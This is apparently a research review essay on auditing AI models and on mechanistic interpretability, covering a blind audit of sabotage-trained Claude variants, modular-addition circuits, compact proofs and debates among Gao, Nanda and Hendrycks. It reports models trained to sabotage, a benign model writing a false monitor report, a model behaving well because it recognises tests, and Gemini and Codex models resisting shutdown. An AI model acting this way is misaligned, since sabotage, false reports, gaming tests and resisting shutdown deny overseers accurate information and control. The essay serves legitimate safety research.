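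### Clearing a model and calling for action

Clearing a model takes more than one transcript, although a single transcript can be enough to justify action. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* with a blind test of Anthropic's own audit. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and added two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

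The auditor got all five right. He estimated a greater than 97% chance that the saboteurs were trying to sabotage the company, and said he would try hard to block their broad deployment. His estimate for the benign models was below 50% but above zero, partly because one of them had written a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. Anthropic would have followed this up in a real audit.

The automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs on its own. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries, because all five models also misbehaved in minor, erratic ways. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An average is a poor basis for clearing a model because a rare but serious act barely changes it.

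The type of misbehaviour also matters. A separate test for subtle flaws that might indicate sabotage found some in the benign models too. Only the saboteurs committed acts that a mistake could not explain, such as deliberate destruction or openly stating an intention to sabotage. Such acts justify restricting the model before anyone understands their cause, while a subtle flaw justifies a closer look.

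How much evidence is enough depends on the costs of being wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is dangerous, $H$ the harm from failing to act if it is, and $D$ the cost of acting if it is not. If action would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

$$pH > (1-p)D \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{D}{D + H}$$

If the harm would be 50 times as bad as a delay, a probability of harm above about 2% justifies the delay. Permanently withdrawing a useful model is a greater loss, so it requires a higher probability. Reading another hundred transcripts takes so little effort that almost any unexplained warning sign justifies it. None of these actions requires proof of a harmful aim, because a confused agent that deletes a hospital's records does as much damage as a malicious one. To conclude that the model has a harmful aim, the investigator also has to rule out confusion and habit, using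 tests for which the three explanations predict different results.

Clearing a model is hard because a search that finds nothing may just have been weak. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an AI agent solved an auditing game 13% of the time under standard settings. Suppose an investigator starts with a 10% probability that a model has a hidden aim, and the agent finds such aims 13% of the time and never raises a false alarm. One unsuccessful search then lowers the probability only to about 8.8%.

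The number of trials also limits what a test can rule out. Google DeepMind saw no resistance in 1,000 runs with clear instructions, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million similar uses would produce up to about 3,000 failures. The bound applies only to situations like those tested.

Before clearing a model of a behaviour, investigators should show that their audit finds that behaviour in models where someone has planted it, including models trained to conceal it. The sample should be large enough to detect the lowest rate that would matter in use. Investigators should also check whether good results depend on the model suspecting a test, and read the worst transcripts as well as looking at average scores. The audit by Treutlein and colleagues meets only part of this standard, as they acknowledge, because their saboteurs did not try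 to hide. It therefore supports the claim that a model is not an overt saboteur, but does not show that the model has no harmful aim.

A clearance should also lapse when new evidence undermines it, even if that evidence doesn't support an accusation. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, not to a finding that the models meant harm.

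## Whether an explanation of a network can be complete

Anthropic stopped investigating the destructive actions of Claude Mythos Preview once it had found a factor that changed them. That was useful, but nobody would call it a complete explanation. Researchers do sometimes claim to have explained a much smaller network completely. Whether they are right depends on what they mean, because people call an explanation complete for at least four reasons:

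- It describes every component of the network and what each one does.
- It accounts for all of the network's performance.
- It answers every relevant question about the behaviour.
- It includes enough for a stated purpose, such as removing the behaviour.

None of these is the same as circuit completeness, which only measures whether a circuit leaves out components that matter.

### A network that adds on a circle

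The usual example of a fully explained network is a small transformer that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around after a maximum, as hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. It had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and its training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

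The team claims to "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Place each number on several circles. On circle $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle.
2. Combine the two inputs with the standard identities from trigonometry. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of the two inputs, so that $\alpha + \beta = w_k(a+b)$, then

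$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\sin\beta + \sin\alpha\cos\beta$$

3. Give each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.
4. Add the scores from all the circles.

The network needs several circles because the closest wrong candidate scores about 0.998 on any one of them. A different wrong candidate is closest on each circle, so the right answer stands out when the scores are added.

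Several kinds of evidence support this account. The network represents the numbers with only six of 56 possible frequencies (values of $k$), and five of these matter in later steps. The weights that turn the MLP neurons into scores consist almost entirely of the cosines and sines of those five frequencies. The predicted values of $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the relevant directions of the neurons' activations. Ablating the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while ablating the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance.

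### How complete the account is

Nanda and colleagues claim to have reverse-engineered the network's algorithm, which is a narrower claim than having explained each of the network's more than 200,000 weights. Their account summarises what the weights do together and does not describe every component. Two of the attention heads help to multiply the cosines and sines, while the other two make the input signals larger. Most neurons fit a simple formula with a single frequency, but some do not.

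The explanation does better on performance. The team replaced the network's scores with the best-fitting sum of the five cosines, which captured 95% of their variation. The loss on new pairs fell from 0.00000024 to 0.000000047, so the explanation was slightly better at addition than the network. It therefore covers all of the network's performance if that means right answers, but not if it means the exact scores, because it omits the other 5% of the variation, which makes the network slightly worse.

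Whether the account answers every relevant question depends on which questions count as relevant. It helped explain grokking, which the team had not built into the task. In grokking, a network like this one first memorises its training examples and, after about 10,000 passes through them, abruptly starts to get new pairs right. Nanda and colleagues followed the five frequencies through training and found that the circular mechanism had developed gradually before this jump in accuracy, which came while the network was discarding its memorised answers. But knowing the algorithm is not enough to explain why training led to these five frequencies, or why the network learned this algorithm instead of another.

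For some purposes, the account is more than enough. Someone predicting the network's answers only needs to know that it adds, and someone measuring its accuracy can try all 12,769 pairs. Someone editing the network to disable the ability only needs to know the five frequencies.

### The Clock and the Pizza

*Progress measures* describes one algorithm that a network can use for addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this algorithm the Clock and show that similar networks can use a different one. They trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to give every token the same weight. Both reached 100% accuracy, but the network with fixed attention did not use the Clock.

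Its algorithm, the Pizza, also places the numbers on a circle but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On a 12-hour dial, the sums 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 10 + 6 all give 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line that runs from 2 through the centre to 8. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint, much like finding which slice of pizza a piece of pepperoni is on.

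The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 1 + 7 should give 8 and 2 + 8 should give 10, but both midpoints are at the centre. This weakness shows in the scores that the two algorithms give a candidate $c$:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor shrinks as the two inputs move towards opposite sides of a circle. With only one of its circles, the Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero when the inputs were certain distances apart. It reached 100% by combining circles on which different pairs of inputs were opposite each other.

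The difference probably arises because the Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which an MLP layer can easily compute. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between fixed and ordinary, they found a sharp switch from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched. These results partly answer the question the Clock account left open.

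When the team isolated one circle in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores, but the Clock formula still accounted for about 75%. The Clock was the wrong algorithm for this network, so adding detail to it would not have produced a complete explanation. A researcher who knew only the Clock could have taken the 75% as a sign that the explanation was correct but incomplete, and looked for the remaining 25%.

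Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study. The team deliberately varied attention strength across the networks, so these percentages do not measure how often an ordinary transformer avoids circles. They do show that an explanation of how one network adds does not necessarily apply to others. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still calls the algorithm for modular addition "fully reverse-engineered", which is best read as a claim about particular networks.

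Even the number of algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats the Clock and Pizza algorithms as versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. Among the numbers 0 to 14, for example, only 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In both kinds of network, a group of neurons responds to numbers at nearly equal intervals, such as every fourth one. Each group narrows down the answer, and several groups together identify it.

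### Whether more detail makes an explanation better

Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about mechanisms in biology and neuroscience. Carl Craver and David Kaplan reject the idea that an explanation improves with every added detail. They think an explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" and is complete when it includes everything relevant to that contrast.

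On this view, the network that adds has a different complete explanation for each contrast. If we ask why it answered 1 rather than 2, the relevant facts are where the inputs lie on the circles and how the network combines them. If we ask why it learned the Clock rather than the Pizza, the relevant facts include the strength of attention and the width of the layers in training. The 5% of variation that the five cosines miss is relevant to why the loss is 0.00000024 rather than five times lower, but not to why the network gets a sum right rather than wrong.

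Defenders of abstraction think that leaving out detail can make an explanation better as well as shorter. Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argue that it can reveal how a system's organisation produces its behaviour, which a full description of the parts may hide. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice think that explaining why very different systems behave alike requires showing that their differences don't matter. Similarly, the account based on remainders covers both the Clock and the Pizza because it leaves out how they combine their inputs. Adding the Clock's multiplication would make the account false of the Pizza.

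Craver and Kaplan could accept this example. If we want to know why both networks can add, the multiplication is irrelevant, so a complete explanation leaves it out. The remaining dispute is whether such an abstract account explains anything by itself or only summarises two mechanisms that are the actual explanations. A researcher who wants to edit a network has a practical reason to want the mechanisms, because the remainder account does not identify which connections to cut.

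Defining completeness relative to a contrast suits a stopping rule well, because the interpreter can state the contrast in advance. The interpreter still has to decide how large an effect makes a component relevant. Almost every weight in a language model probably changes some output slightly, so counting every effect would mean describing every component.

### Matching the network's own steps

The Clock and Pizza algorithms give the same answers, so the correct explanation has to match more than the outputs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) try to define what else it must match. They hold that a network which generalises contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the computations and representations it has learned. They call the ideal statement of this explanation the "ur-explanation" and consider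 it unique.

An explanation is then explanatorily faithful to the extent that

$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{at every layer } i$$

where $s_i$ are the intermediate values that the explanation gives and $x_i$ are the model's activations on the same inputs. By this standard, the Clock is a poor explanation of a Pizza network even if it always predicts the right sum.

One objection is that a copy of the network would match every activation and explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly answer this by also requiring an explanation to compress what it describes in a way that helps people understand it. They note that a zip file compresses data without helping people understand it. But a shorter explanation usually matches the activations less closely, and the definition does not specify how much accuracy an interpreter may give up for brevity.

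Their view also leaves open whether people could understand the ur-explanation of a large model. They concede that networks may memorise some answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". If a network had simply memorised all 12,769 sums, its ur-explanation would be a table of 12,769 entries, which would be complete but wouldn't help anyone understand addition. They therefore conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise, and call this the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism". They think mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the principle is false.

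In *Evaluating Explanations*, the same two researchers propose judging explanations by several virtues, including accuracy, precision and simplicity. This is more realistic than requiring a perfect match, but the virtues can conflict, and listing them does not establish whether a simple account that is 90% accurate is better than a complicated one that is 95% accurate. The researchers recommend compact proofs, a method that rewards several of the virtues at once.

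### Compact proofs

The method treats an explanation as good in so far as it shortens a proof that the model performs well. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation to calculate a number $b$ from the model's weights, and prove that

$$b \le \bar{s}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the model's true average accuracy. They measure the length of the proof by the number of arithmetic operations the calculation needs, and its tightness by $b/\bar{s}$. Running the model on every possible input gives a perfectly tight bound, but the proof is very long and requires no understanding. Claiming only that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work and is useless. An explanation helps if it gives a high guarantee from a short calculation.

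They tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP layer, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Attention is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, so 40 gets about 3.4 times as much as 39.

The proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, rather than all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. This is enough because the head's output is a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers cannot push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. For example, if the model gives the right answer on 10, 10, 40, 30 and on 25, 25, 40, 30, it must also be right on 10, 25, 40, 30.

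An even shorter proof uses the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size. It groups all the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for the group.

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
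| The same, without a correction for incompatible worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first use of the mechanism made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next step made the proof only 16 times shorter and lowered the guarantee by 25 percentage points. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally relied on more knowledge of the mechanism and gave looser bounds. Gross and colleagues found that the parts of the calculation they could not shorten were also parts they did not understand well.

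They also found some evidence that better explanations give tighter bounds. Several of the short proofs treat attention as depending only on size, which is nearly true in some networks and less so in others. The guarantee was higher in networks where this was closer to true, and in the clearest case this accounted for 41% of the differences in the guarantee between networks.

These results illustrate how the virtues conflict, since the simplifications that shorten a proof also make it a less faithful description of the network. The method lets an interpreter measure how much each simplification reduces accuracy, though it does not remove the conflict. The interpreter could then set a stopping rule such as "guarantee 90% accuracy in fewer than 50 million operations".

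The main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger models is the build-up of small, unexplained errors. A proof has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way. Suppose a model's score for the right answer leads by 3, and 100 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.1. If the signs are random, the total error will typically be around 1, and the model will almost always be right. But the errors could add up to 10, so the proof cannot guarantee that the model is right. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in small networks. When they approximated three matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial.

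They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors fail to build up. If so, an interpreter could know every mechanism in a model and still be unable to write a short proof that it works. A poor guarantee would then be only weak evidence that the explanation has left something out. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues gave the same warning about their guarantees for group multiplication. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with a typical case, which might make the method practical for larger models but would no longer give a strict guarantee.

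### The case for ambitious understanding

Researchers who work on language models disagree about whether to aim for a near-complete explanation. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI argues that they should. He compares studying a model through its behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which shows the program's internal state, often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects a similar benefit from studying a model's internals when behaviour alone cannot show whether the model is scheming. He also thinks future systems will differ greatly from current ones, so a safety method is more likely to keep working, or at least to give warning before it fails, if its developers know why it works.

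Gao accepts that the field has no precise definition of full understanding, but he thinks researchers can measure progress without one. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they use weaker tests and gradually make them harder. The 2022 circuit for the indirect object task contained 26 whole attention heads, and he says his team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (the separate numbers a head works with).

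In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to follow. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

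One of these tasks was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One early neuron detects either kind of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. The team could draw the whole circuit, which has 12 nodes and nine connections. The model could still do the task when they replaced everything outside a circuit with average values, but it did badly when they ablated only the circuit.

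Another circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The team predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This strongly supports the explanation, because it predicted an error that the team had not used to find the circuit.

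The quotation circuit is complete for its task, but the task uses only nine of the 41 connections between the circuit's four main components and the rest of the network. The others presumably serve different behaviours. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further towards describing every component. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have an explanation of their own, which is not true of ordinary models.

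Sparse models are also very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The researchers have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, but they chose those three because they looked simple. They also have preliminary results from a method that trains a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and translates between their activations. If this method worked well, researchers could study the sparse model to explain the ordinary one. Without it, the results show that a network can be made easier to explain, but not that networks already in use can be explained in the same way.

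A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that full understanding is possible even in principle. A large model contains far more detail than one person can hold in mind. Looking up the relevant detail for a particular question would not be enough to make the answer certain, because the person would also have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. The commenter adds that self-repair and components that work against the right answer make even approximate confidence hard to reach. This objection applies most strongly to certainty about every possible input. Gao's measures do not require certainty, and he concedes that full understanding might be impossible, but he thinks the possible benefit justifies the attempt.

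### The case for stopping when the practical question is answered

Neel Nanda, first author of the modular addition study, now argues for a more limited goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, his team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks. The team had been disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own, and found that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviours that now matter, such as long reasoning by agents in complex environments.

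The team's main example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's standard tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers found the model's signal for being tested by comparing its activations on prompts about a test with those on prompts about ordinary use. When they suppressed this signal, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple method required no detailed understanding of the model. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years developing, did not do better.

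The team drew a similar lesson from its own research on sparse autoencoders. For months it had measured how accurately the autoencoders could reconstruct a model's activations, without learning whether they were useful. It learned more by testing them on practical tasks. The autoencoders were good at revealing unexpected things about a model, but they usually performed worse than simpler methods when the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

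The team therefore recommends choosing a practical question, trying the simplest methods first and stopping when one of them works. It did this when it studied Gemini's resistance to shutdown, and found that reading the model's reasoning and changing the prompt were enough. For more open-ended research, the team suggests setting a time limit, often as short as two weeks. If the researchers have found no objective test of their idea by then, they may extend the limit once. This keeps the search for an explanation from continuing indefinitely.

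*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also gives a reason to expect incomplete explanations. The team interprets the evidence as showing that networks have some clear structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, and "a long tail of increasingly messy and arcane heuristics" that also affects performance. Past successes came from studying the clear structure, and researchers have made little progress on the rest. The team is willing to ignore the messy part or limit the damage it could do.

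A practical answer may hold only for the case that prompted it. Palisade Research later found that the clarified instructions that stopped Gemini from resisting shutdown did not always stop some of OpenAI's Codex models. Nanda's team could not examine those models and could only guess that training on programming had made them treat the shutdown script as a puzzle. A deeper explanation of Gemini might have shown when other models would also comply, but nobody has demonstrated this.

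*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an online reply, warns that if researchers keep only what wins on practical measures, they may discard work that increases understanding but has no immediate use. Studying a model's internals takes more resources than methods that use only its behaviour, and the results have to compete with those methods. The team partly accepts this concern. It wants some researchers to continue with ambitious work, and it counts a correct prediction about a model as a practical test, so research like the study of nested brackets can still qualify.

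### The case against the mechanistic quest

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) are more pessimistic about the approach as a whole. They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather. Meteorologists study larger patterns in the atmosphere instead of following every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should do the same.

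Some researchers argue that no explanation can be both short enough to grasp and detailed enough to be useful. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a far smaller model should be able to do the same job. A summary would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

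Sometimes a large network has a short explanation. A few lines describe what over 200,000 weights do in the network that adds. But addition follows a simple rule, and most of what a language model does probably doesn't. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote a similar remark by Geoffrey Hinton, who said that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem long ago. Their argument is weaker against explanations of a single behaviour, such as how a model closes quoted text, because these don't need to fit the whole model into a paragraph.

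Their other main argument is that the returns from over a decade of research have been "roughly nonexistent". Their most relevant example is a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to be responsible for one task, but the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Some of the other examples are less relevant to reverse-engineering, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to affect a decision but do not describe a mechanism.

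*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford, disputes the claim that the field has led to nothing. One of its examples is the discovery of induction heads, which helped researchers design better versions of another kind of language model. This answers that claim, but better model designs are not evidence that a complete explanation is possible or that interpretability has made models safer.

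Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models. They favour representation engineering, a method Hendrycks has helped develop that reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. In practice, it is close to the method that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They differ from Nanda's team mainly in thinking that the study of neurons and circuits has achieved almost nothing, while the team sees partial progress with some useful applications.

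### Disagreements about facts and about aims

The most important factual disagreement is over how much of a model's behaviour follows rules that people could understand. Some networks may look messier than they are because researchers analyse them in the wrong terms. Researchers had thought that networks trained on modular multiplication used every frequency, which suggested a complicated algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* analysed them with a transform suited to multiplication and found that they use only a few. The networks turn multiplication into addition and then use the familiar method for addition. This supports Gao's hope, although habits learned from internet text may not follow an exact rule as multiplication does.

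Results from sparse autoencoders are harder to interpret. Larger autoencoders capture concepts that smaller ones miss. Gao could take this as evidence that the unexplained part keeps shrinking, and Nanda's team as evidence that the list of concepts shows no sign of ending. It would help to know whether each increase in size explains a similar share of the model's still unexplained performance or a rapidly falling one.

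They also disagree about how closely future systems will resemble current models. Gao expects very capable systems to look quite different, which is a reason to pursue general understanding. Nanda's team expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current language models, so practical methods developed now would still apply.

More evidence would not settle every disagreement, because these researchers also want different things from an explanation. Gao wants to understand how networks work and judges progress by how much of a model's performance an explanation can reproduce under strict tests. Nanda's team wants advanced AI to turn out well, and asks only whether an explanation is good enough for a task that serves this aim. To the objection that this is just giving up, the team answers "Maybe?" and says it has given up on complete reverse-engineering but not on safety.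 Hendrycks and Hiscott want to measure and control properties such as honesty directly, whether or not anyone can trace them to a circuit.

These aims lead to different decisions about when to stop. Suppose a developer finds a direction in a model's activations that reliably reduces deception in tests, but nobody knows why it works. Nanda's team could accept using it in the current model after comparing it with simpler methods and looking for side effects. Gao would want to know what the direction changes before relying on it in the next model.
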